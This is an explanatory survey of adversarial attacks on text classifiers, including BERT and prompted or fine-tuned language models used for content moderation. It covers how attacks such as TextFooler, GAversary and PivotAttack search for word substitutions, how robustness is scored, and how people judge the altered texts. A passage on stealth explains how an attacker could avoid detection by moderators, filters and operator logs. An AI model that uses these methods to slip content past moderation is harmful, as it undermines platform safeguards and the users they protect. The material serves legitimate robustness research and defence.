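# Adversarial robustness of text classifiers: the limits of accuracy and the role of stealthy attacks in testing defences

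## Text classifiers, attacks on them and the numbers used to score both

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, permitted post or hate speech. Email providers, social networks and online shops run these programs on far more messages than people could read. Some writers change the wording of their messages to get an incorrect label. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving correct labels when someone alters the text to make it err. The problem predates modern neural networks, since researchers built such texts against simple spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

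### How a classifier arrives at a label

Much of the research on attacks concerns encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The best known is BERT, from 2018. Its developers hid about 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a large body of text and trained the network to predict them from the surrounding words. The smaller version has 110 million parameters, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds a small layer, the classification head, and trains the network on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. A few thousand examples are typically enough, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

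The head produces a raw score $l_c$ for each label $c$, and a formula called the softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_c)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i)}$$

The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. That probability is the confidence score, and many attacks rely on tracking how it changes.

A large language model can also classify text from a prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, describe the system they use at Meta. They combine an instruction, the text of a policy and the post into one prompt, estimate the probability that the post violates the policy, and label it a violation if that probability reaches a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data, according to how they want to balance missed violations against posts wrongly labelled as violations.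 They also train the model further for the task, which is not done for a purely prompted classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard similarly takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. Developers can then change the rules by rewriting the policy instead of relabelling a dataset. But the policy's wording becomes another source of error. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that minor changes to it can alter the decision on the same post.

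Encoders remain in use because they are cheap to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four English benchmarks of sentiment and topic. The encoders were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Both language models are now well behind the best available, so the accuracy comparison may have shifted. The cost gap should last longer, because a language model generates its answer token by token even when the answer is a single label. The accuracy results also depend on the task. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted language models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, while encoders beat most of them on topic and genre.

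Language models have advanced furthest in content moderation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that they outperform the moderation systems that platforms currently deploy, though they are still hard to run in real time across a whole platform. In July, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) said such models were still not widely deployed on their own because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English. Meta is an exception, or at least an early case. In March, Meta (2026) announced more advanced AI systems for finding scams and other severe violations across its apps. By June, language models had taken over about half of the company's human review requests, according to a Financial Times story relayed in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Employees have since complained that the systems miss nuance and remove posts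 they should leave up. Meta replied that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). This dispute concerns mistakes on posts in general, not mistakes that someone has deliberately caused.

### Evasion, backdoors and what the attacker can see

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained classifier. If the classifier mislabels the altered text although the correct label has not changed, the text is an adversarial example. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a BERT classifier that correctly labelled the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films".

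In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that a chosen feature of the input, the trigger, later makes the classifier output a chosen label. The attacker needs access to both the training process and the texts that the classifier later receives, whereas an evasion attacker needs only the texts.

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Threat models for evasion attacks differ mostly in what the attacker can observe.

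An attacker with a full copy of the classifier can compute gradients, which measure how fast the classifier's error would grow with a small change to each number in its internal representation of the text. HotFlip, an attack from 2018, uses gradients to pick promising replacements without trying them all, according to *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). Few outsiders have a copy of a company's spam filter, but Vassilev and colleagues defend assuming that the attacker has a full copy as a way to test against the worst case.

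Other attackers can only send texts to the classifier and look at what comes back. Each such request is a query. If the reply includes a confidence score, the attacker can search by trial. TextFooler, an attack from 2020 that recurs throughout this literature, ranks the words of a text by how much they matter to the score. It then takes them in that order, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a substitute that lowers the score of the correct label. It stops when the label flips or the words run out. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, write such a search as a chain of $k$ small edits, where $y^*$ is the correct label and $\hat{x}_i$ the text after $i$ edits:

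$$P(y^* \mid x) > P(y^* \mid \hat{x}_1) > \dots > P(y^* \mid \hat{x}_k)$$

A classifier is hardest to attack when it returns only the final label. Most edits then leave the output unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which ones bring the text closer to a wrong label. The Boundary Attack introduced one way around this. It starts with an input that already gets the wrong label and moves step by step back toward the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. Outsiders often face the same limit with language models behind a commercial interface. Valdes Gonzalez notes that these models typically return a label or a rough stand-in for a probability, while a fine-tuned encoder exposes its scores to whoever runs it.

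More access to the model generally helps an attacker. *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests, tested four attacks that do not use gradients and one that does, and the gradient-based attack had the highest success rate on both datasets. The attacks also differed in how they chose replacements, so the result only suggests that greater access made the difference.

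### Why text has no counterpart to invisible noise

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks developed mainly around images. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can change thousands of them by amounts too small to see. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person, so the correct label clearly hasn't changed.

An attacker cannot change text in such small steps. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains the difficulty. A classifier converts words into numbers, and an attacker can compute which way to shift them, but the shifted numbers usually correspond to no word. The attacker has to use an actual word or character instead, and a reader can see the change. Lookalike letters from another alphabet come closest to an exception, since they may look the same on screen, but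 a program that checks character codes can find them easily.

The jump may also change what the text means. In one of the TextFooler outputs that Morris and colleagues collected, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. It is hard to call that an error, because a person reading the new sentence might well do the same. This example lacks validity, which requires that people would still give the altered text its original label. A small enough change to an image more or less guarantees validity, but someone has to check altered text for it.

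### Four kinds of constraint

Attacks on text are therefore subject to constraints, which are rules about which alterations count. Morris and colleagues sort them into four kinds and show how each can be violated by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
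| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | The characters stay mostly the same | "Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

The constraints an attack should obey depend on its use. A student trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. A person uploading a pirated document doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the people downloading it know it has been altered and don't mind. Non-suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework would stand out in an academic paper. The semantics constraint mostly serves to protect validity, but it can fail to do so. If the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore"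 keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Attack programs enforce constraints with automatic checks that stand in for human judgement. TextFooler accepts a synonym if the numerical representations of the two words have a similarity of at least 0.5, while an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, required 0.75. A lower threshold gives the search more words to choose from, which raises the success rate even if the search itself is no better. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgement, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

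### Three scores and the arithmetic between them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack, which many papers call adversarial or robust accuracy, is the share of test texts that it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts to which the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wanted.

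Attackers normally leave alone the texts that the classifier already gets wrong, since there is nothing to gain from them. In that case the three scores are tied together:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, to classify film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as positive or negative. Its clean accuracy was 88.96%, and its accuracy under attack by TextFooler was 17.82%. Out of 10,000 reviews, the classifier would get 8,896 right before the attack and 1,782 after it. The attack would have flipped the classification of 7,114 of the 8,896 reviews it tried, a success rate of about 80%. The classifier would have misclassified the other 1,104 reviews even without the attack, so they count as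 errors in both accuracies.

Some papers use the same words for a different quantity. Gupta and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as 100 minus the attack success rate. If the success rate counts only attacked texts, that gives about 20% for the classifier above instead of 17.82%. The difference is small here, but it equals (1 − clean accuracy) × (1 − success rate), so it grows as clean accuracy falls and as the attack gets weaker. If a classifier gives every text the same label on a task with three equally common labels, no edit can change its output, so the attack success rate is zero. Its adversarial accuracy by Gupta and colleagues' definition is then 100%, although its accuracy under attack is 33%. Their own results include a similar case, in which a defence that deletes random parts of the input had the best adversarial accuracy on a three-label task while its clean accuracy was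 close to chance. They report clean accuracy alongside, so a careful reader can spot the problem, but not if another table copies only the adversarial figure.

Accuracy under attack also depends on which attack is used. The DeBERTa classifier that scored 17.82% under TextFooler scored 31.39% under BAE, another attack that substitutes words. The number of queries allowed matters too. Gupta and colleagues, who set no limit, point out that a lower limit makes any classifier look more robust and that the field has not agreed on one. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the score is best read as an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker under the same constraints.

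### The reader, the filter and the operator

None of these scores measures whether anyone would notice the attack. Stealth usually means how hard an attack is to notice, but the term is precise only when the observer is specified. Text attacks may face three observers.

One observer is the human reader, such as the recipient of a scam or a moderator checking a reported post. Researchers measure this kind of stealth by asking people which texts they think a computer has altered; the suspicion score is the share of texts they pick out. Another observer is an automated filter that inspects texts for signs of tampering, such as a grammar checker, a test of how improbable the word sequence is, or an anomaly detector trained on known attacks. A third is the service's operator, who can watch the traffic as well as the text. Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box attacks typically take up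 to about 1,000 queries. A researcher can easily run that many, but hundreds of near-identical messages from one account could easily look odd to a mail provider.

One observer may catch an attack that another misses. A reader will mentally correct "5umm3r" and may think nothing of it, but a spelling checker will flag it. "Gargantuan character interaction", which TextFooler produced from "Great character interaction", contains no misspelling but sounds odd to readers. A final message that reads naturally may follow many failed attempts recorded in the operator's logs. An attacker can avoid leaving that record by training a substitute classifier, working out the alteration on it, and sending the real system only the finished text in a single message. This works only if the alteration also fools the real classifier.

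## Attack experiments: what clean accuracy leaves out

Clean accuracy is an average over unaltered texts, whereas robustness concerns the worst text that an attacker could make from each one. Formally, let $x$ be a text with correct label $y$, let $f$ be the classifier, and let $S(x)$ be the set of texts that the constraints allow an attacker to make from $x$, including $x$ itself. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

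$$A_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]\big] \qquad A_{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big]$$

The minimum is 1 only if the classifier labels every text in $S(x)$ correctly. Because $x$ belongs to $S(x)$, any text that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards clean accuracy, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. But clean accuracy sets no lower limit on robust accuracy, so a classifier with a clean accuracy of 95% can have a robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 95%.

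The gap can be large because $S(x)$ is large. Suppose an attacker may replace ten words of a review and has five acceptable synonyms for each. Each of the ten positions then has six options, including the original word, so there are $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions of the review. A classifier that errs on one version in a million would still err on about 60 of them, and the attacker needs only one. Errors that rare would hardly ever show up in an ordinary test set.

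### Two errors of measurement

Nobody can check 60 million versions of every review, so researchers use attack experiments to search for failures and report how often they find one. A weak search misses failures, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

The choice of $S(x)$ can cause the opposite error. If the constraints are loose, $S(x)$ includes texts whose correct label has changed. The experiment then counts the classifier's new label as a mistake even when it is right, and the classifier looks less robust than it is. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, make this explicit by treating the human annotator as a second classifier. A small alteration may move the text across the model's boundary between two labels but not the human's, while a larger one moves it across both, so that the text is no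 longer adversarial.

An experiment can contain both errors. Let $\hat{S}$ be a loose set that contains the valid set $S$, and let $M$ be the measured accuracy under attack. Then $M \geq A_{\text{robust}}(\hat{S})$ because the search is imperfect, and $A_{\text{robust}}(\hat{S}) \leq A_{\text{robust}}(S)$ because the set is loose. So $M$ may be higher or lower than $A_{\text{robust}}(S)$, the value the experimenter wanted to measure.

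*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), which introduced a benchmark of attacks on misinformation classifiers, notes that there is no easy way to choose a similarity threshold that guarantees validity. The benchmark's developers read the 20 altered texts with the best quality scores in each of four tasks. The meaning had changed substantially in eight of the rumour threads, five of the fact-checking texts, one of the partisan news articles and none of the propaganda sentences. Swapping a name or number can reverse a factual claim while the automatic score stays high.

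### TextFooler against BERT

TextFooler gave the field an early and much-repeated demonstration of the gap between the two accuracies. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who sees confidence scores but nothing inside the model. To rank the words of a text, the attack deletes each in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

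$$I_w = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct label and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If deleting $w$ flips the label, the importance $I_w$ also includes the rise in the new label's score. The attack skips function words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to break the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near-synonyms and applies two checks. The substitute must be the same part of speech, and the new text must stay close in meaning to the old one, according to a program that turns both into lists of numbers and compares them. If several surviving candidates flip the label, the attack picks the one closest in meaning to the original. (Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as the minimum similarity between a word and its synonym, whereas Morris and colleagues list 0.5 for the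 same attack.)

Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets. The results for BERT were:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 |
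| News topics (AG) | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

BERT was more accurate under attack than the two older kinds of network in the study, one of which fell to 0.0% on the long film reviews. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are in general harder to attack. That fits their comparison of BERT with its predecessors, but clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness across the datasets in the table. BERT was almost equally accurate on Yelp and fake news when the text was clean, but under attack it was three times as accurate on fake news. The fake-news figure also doesn't show that the attack easily made the classifier label real articles as fake, but had much more trouble making it label fake articles as real, which is what a writer of fake news would want.

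In the same study, when the attack changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was 68.3% instead of 11.5% on short film reviews, and 80.8% instead of 12.5% on news topics. An evaluator who used only this weaker search might have concluded that BERT was fairly robust.

Reusing adversarial examples made against other models is another weak search. Jin and colleagues gave BERT the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the two older networks, and it labelled 90.2% of one set and 87.9% of the other correctly. That is close to its clean accuracy of 90.9%, but a search aimed at BERT itself reduced its accuracy to 13.6%. Different models fail on different texts, so a fixed collection of altered texts is a poor test of a model that wasn't attacked to create it.

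The study also tried a looser $S(x)$, without the check on the meaning of the whole text. This reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 6.2%, compared with 11.5% with the check. But some of the extra successful attacks used poor substitutes, such as replacing "very expressive" with "very diction" in a review's description of animated faces.

### A measure based on single words

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that many successful attacks change just one word. One attack they examined did so in about two thirds of the adversarial examples it made from film reviews. They based a measure of robustness, $\rho$, on this observation.

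Take a text that the classifier labels correctly and any word from the classifier's vocabulary. The attacker may put that word in place of any one word of the text. The pair of text and word passes only if the label stays correct wherever the word goes, and $\rho$ is the share of pairs that pass:

$$\rho(f) = \frac{\big|\{((x,y),w) \in D^+ \times V : f(x') = y \text{ for all } x' \in S(x,w)\}\big|}{|D^+| \cdot |V|}$$

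$D^+$ is the set of correctly classified texts, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $S(x,w)$ is the set of texts formed by replacing one word of $x$ with $w$.

$\rho$ resembles the worst-case formula, but it takes the worst position for each word and then averages over words. A classifier can therefore have a high $\rho$ and still be easy to attack. Xu and colleagues estimated BERT's $\rho$ on film reviews at 86.4%. The vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so the remaining 13.6% means roughly 4,000 words could flip the label of an average review. Their attack, SP-Attack, tries only the 50 most disruptive words and picks the result that best preserves fluency and meaning. It succeeded on 93.5% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

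Their figures also suggest that an incomplete search overstates $\rho$. Trying every word in every position took 115 hours on a graphics processor and gave a $\rho$ of 83.8% for film reviews. A faster method that stops after a run of failed attempts gave an estimate of 86.4%, which is probably higher because the method misses some of the words that work.

On the other side, $\rho$ has no constraint on meaning at all. It counts a flip even if the new word is "awful" in place of "superb", so its level understates robustness. This matters less when the same texts serve to compare several classifiers, as in these results for BERT on a hate speech dataset:

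| How the classifier was trained | Clean accuracy (%) | $\rho$ on test texts (%) | SP-Attack success rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 94.5 | 71.4 | 92.1 |
| With random word replacements | 94.3 | 83.2 | 89.2 |
| With A2T, an earlier attack built for adversarial training | 93.4 | 82.1 | 87.3 |
| With SP-Defense | 93.7 | 92.5 | 64.4 |

The four classifiers lie within about one percentage point of each other on ordinary texts. On $\rho$ they span 21 points.

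SP-Defense, proposed by Xu and colleagues, replaces one word in half of each training batch with the word predicted from the gradients to do the most harm. The other half mixes unaltered texts with texts that contain random replacements or words typical of a different label. Averaged over four datasets, SP-Defense lowered SP-Attack's success rate by 30.4 percentage points for BERT and by 21.2 for a smaller model, DistilBERT. In 20 of 24 tests, it also lowered the success rate of three earlier attacks, which can change several words.

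SP-Defense failed in some cases that the averages don't show. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the attack's success rate was 73.2% before the defence and 73.4% after it. Even where SP-Defense worked best, the attack still succeeded on a third of the texts. The two robustness scores also don't always agree. On film reviews, A2T training cut the attack's success rate on BERT from 93.5% to 69.3%, but $\rho$ on the test texts fell by a point. Most of the attack's successes seem valid, since people judged that 93% of its altered film reviews kept their label, compared with 69% of TextFooler's.

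### GAversary and the case for unrealistic edits

A stronger search with fewer limits can lower the measured accuracy further. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, an attack based on a genetic algorithm. GAversary keeps a population of altered versions of a text, each stored as a list of word replacements. It favours versions that bring the classifier closer to a wrong label, combines the replacements of two such versions at random, and adds a new replacement that suits the neighbouring words. TextFooler replaces words one after another in a single sequence, whereas GAversary explores many combinations and can discard an early replacement that didn't help.

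The study compared GAversary with two existing attacks, A2T and BAE. WordCNN is a small network of a type that predates BERT.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Under A2T (%) | Under BAE (%) | Under GAversary (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WordCNN, film reviews | 76.83 | 44.28 | 27.58 | 5.82 |
| BERT, film reviews | 84.24 | 59.76 | 36.49 | 19.51 |
| WordCNN, news topics | 91.57 | 82.22 | 73.93 | 56.89 |
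| BERT, news topics | 95.14 | 82.86 | 81.55 | 73.17 |

Depending on the attack, an evaluator could report that the same WordCNN still classifies 44%, 28% or 6% of film reviews correctly. GAversary, which produced the lowest figure, changed 21.37% of the words in those reviews, compared with 12.85% for BAE, and needed about 92 queries per review instead of 59.

Singh and colleagues defend this trade-off for tests that a developer runs offline. They argue that an evaluator in finance, law or medicine may want to expose as many weaknesses as possible, even with unrealistic edits. The extra queries also matter little, because no operator is watching for them. This is a reasonable way to find faults, because it is useful for a developer to learn that a model depends heavily on one word, even if a real attacker would not have written the altered sentence.

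GAversary is less convincing as a way of measuring robustness because it places no constraint on part of speech or similarity in meaning, so some of the fall from 27.58% to 5.82% may come from texts whose correct label changed. Singh and colleagues report an automatic similarity score only slightly below BAE's (0.83 against 0.85), but such scores can stay high when the meaning changes. They also found repeated errors, such as "per" in place of "the". BAE's output also has problems. In one review, it replaced "melodrama" with "shame" and "tears" with "greed".

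The heavier editing may also have been unnecessary. The comparison left out TextFooler, which in 2019 had already cut accuracy to 2.8% for a WordCNN and 11.5% for BERT on the same kind of film reviews while changing fewer words. The two teams used separately trained models and different settings, so these numbers don't show which attack is stronger, but they suggest that A2T and BAE were fairly easy to beat.

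### Are larger models harder to fool?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far are small and old by current standards. The experiments only partly support the idea that larger language models, which read text far better, are also harder to fool.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of model sizes in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Their main attack uses gradients to choose ten tokens and appends them to the text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the task of judging which of two words was longer, size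 made no difference. Even the smallest model had a clean accuracy of 98% on spam, so clean accuracy did not reveal these differences in robustness.

Model size helped more consistently once Howe and colleagues added adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer rounds of it to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They were also more robust when the attacker placed the added tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end. Still, for every size tested on spam, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and if that trend continues, the defender might eventually gain the advantage.

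How the developer turns a language model into a classifier seems to matter at least as much as its size. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, tested an attack that sees only the final label and may send at most 100 queries. It looks for the small group of words that hold the label in place, then replaces those. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | BERT, fine-tuned | Gemma 3, prompted | Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned |
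| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 9.7 | 39.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Yahoo | 39.7 | 88.7 | 93.5 | 46.2 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 47.5 | 62.2 | 44.1 | 32.1 |
| Amazon | 15.5 | 34.9 | 21.8 | 6.5 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 30.6 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 29.6 |

The last two columns show results for the same model, so size cannot explain the difference between them. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 much harder to fool on every dataset. With only a prompt, it was easier to fool than BERT on four of the five datasets, despite having more than ten times as many parameters. This matters for content moderation, where language models appeal to developers partly because they can write a policy instead of fine-tuning.

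Other comparisons point in different directions:

- In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, a fine-tuned Gemma model with 7 billion parameters beat BERT at fact checking on ordinary texts, with an F-score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.97 against 0.94. But the best attack on it scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. On partisan news the larger model was the harder one to attack.
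- *ZeroGAR* (2026) tested language models that classify items in a network from the text attached to each item. Three models with stronger language abilities lost over 22% of their accuracy under text attacks, and the weaker Vicuna-7B lost 16.09%. One explanation on offer is that a better reader relies more on the meaning of the text, and so suffers more when the meaning misleads. If so, some of the altered texts might mislead a person too.
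- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compared three sizes of reward model, a type of model that scores how good a text is. The middle size, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust.

The studies probably disagree partly because they use different attacks. *FLUKE* (2025) tested different kinds of edit on three sizes of Llama 3.1, using mathematics problems instead of classification. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion one, the harm from spelling changes fell from 10% to 2%, but the harm from negation only fell from 22% to 18%. Scale seems to help most against surface edits. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from greater capacity, but against an attacker who corrupts the labels of the examples in a prompt. That attacker does not change the text being classified, so the result does not carry over to evasion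 attacks.

The largest classifier in these evasion experiments has 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models now available. Those models may be much harder to fool by replacing a word with a synonym, but this needs testing, because robustness does not increase steadily with size among the smaller models.

### Is there a price in clean accuracy?

The evidence that greater robustness lowers clean accuracy is weak at the levels of robustness that text classifiers have reached. Developers therefore can't rely on such a trade-off to infer a classifier's robustness from its clean accuracy.

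Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, trained BERT and other encoders with eight defences. On the SST-2 film reviews, BERT's clean accuracy stayed between 89.8% and 92.6% whatever the defence. Its accuracy under TextFooler ranged from 6.6% without a defence to 43.3% with the best one. That defence also gave slightly higher clean accuracy than the undefended model. The two best defences change the model's confidence during training, so part of their gain may come from making its confidence scores less useful for guiding the attack. Across the other six defences, accuracy under attack still ranged from 8.6% to 15.5%, with little change in clean accuracy.

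Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training usually maintained or improved clean performance. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the defences mostly lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Smaller changes in training can move clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in opposite directions, but this may depend on the attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) describes training BERT on another dataset before its target dataset. In one case, this raised clean accuracy from 78.0% to 80.8% but lowered accuracy under the A2T attack from 58.2% to 54.2%. The same model's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 26.0% to 29.0%.

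A trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable at the extreme, as with a classifier that gives every text the same label. A loose $S(x)$ can also create one artificially. Suppose the constraints let an attacker turn a positive review into a truly negative one that is also in the test data. A classifier that labels this review negative is counted as fooled, while one that labels it positive misclassifies a test example. Tighter constraints can remove this conflict, but better training cannot.

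## Studies with human readers: do the altered texts keep their meaning and pass unnoticed?

Researchers can test an attack's automatic checks directly by asking people whether an altered text still deserves its original label and whether it looks tampered with. Studies that did this found that many "successful" adversarial examples fail at least one of these tests. Estimates of how many fail range from under a tenth to nearly all, largely because the studies asked readers different questions.

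### How the question affects the answer

Earlier studies often asked people how similar the original and altered texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this wording favours the attacker, because two passages that share almost all their words look similar even if one changed word reverses the meaning. They showed the two passages side by side, with the differences highlighted, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten people rated each of 100 successful examples for every combination of attack and dataset. Morris and colleagues proposed an average of 4, or "agree", as the minimum for an acceptable example.

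TextFooler's output averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "can't compares". LanguageTool found 25 errors of that type in the originals and 328 in the altered versions.

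To measure suspicion, Morris and colleagues mixed original film reviews with reviews altered by TextFooler and asked workers whether each was "real or computer-altered". The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but this figure combines their accuracy on both kinds of review. In 1,000 judgements on each kind, they labelled altered reviews computer-altered 57.0% of the time and originals 18.6% of the time.

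### What remains under stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues next built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search but only allows edits that people would probably accept. They asked workers to rate pairs of words and pairs of passages with different automatic similarity scores. They then set the minimum scores at the level where workers agreed on average that the meaning stayed the same, which was 0.9 for words and 0.98 for passages. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit that adds an error detected by LanguageTool.

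| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler (%) | Success rate, TFAdjusted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |

The altered texts were also harder to spot, as workers' accuracy on the short film reviews fell from 69.2% to 58.8%. The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in success. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on 52.9% of short film reviews instead of 10.6%. Removing only the limit on passage similarity raised the success rate to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

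The 10.6% figure may underestimate how often a valid substitution attack exists. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, point out that a similarity threshold set where people agree on average also excludes many substitutions that people would accept. Automatic similarity scores are too rough to remove only the bad ones.

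The same experiment reversed a ranking of two search methods. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but also the looser limit on word similarity. Morris and colleagues ran both searches against the same BERT classifier of short film reviews, under the same constraints:

| Constraints | Search method | Success rate (%) | Queries per text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's | TextFooler's | 91.1 | 77 |
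| TextFooler's | GeneticAttack's | 95.0 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | TextFooler's | 10.6 | 27 |
| TFAdjusted's | GeneticAttack's | 12.0 | 4,432 |

The paper gives TextFooler's success rate on these reviews as 86.6% in one place and 91.1% in another. Under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's, but it needed over 40 times as many queries. Under the strict constraints, its lead was only 1.4 points on 1,000 reviews, which could be chance. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by about 80 points, while changing the search moved it by at most four. So when two attacks use different constraints, the difference in their success rates mostly reflects the constraints.

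### Judging one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues had workers judge single substitutions instead of whole texts. They took 100 substitutions from each of four attacks on BERT and showed each with a few surrounding words. Workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Where it gets its substitutes | Average rating | Rated above 5 (%) |
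| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | Words with similar numerical representations | 3.47 | 24 |
| PWWS | Synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database | 2.70 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for that position | 2.55 | 7 |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for that position | 1.85 | 3 |

In a trial run with isolated word pairs, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. They may have been judging whether both words fitted the same sentence, so Hauser and colleagues added an example to the instructions.

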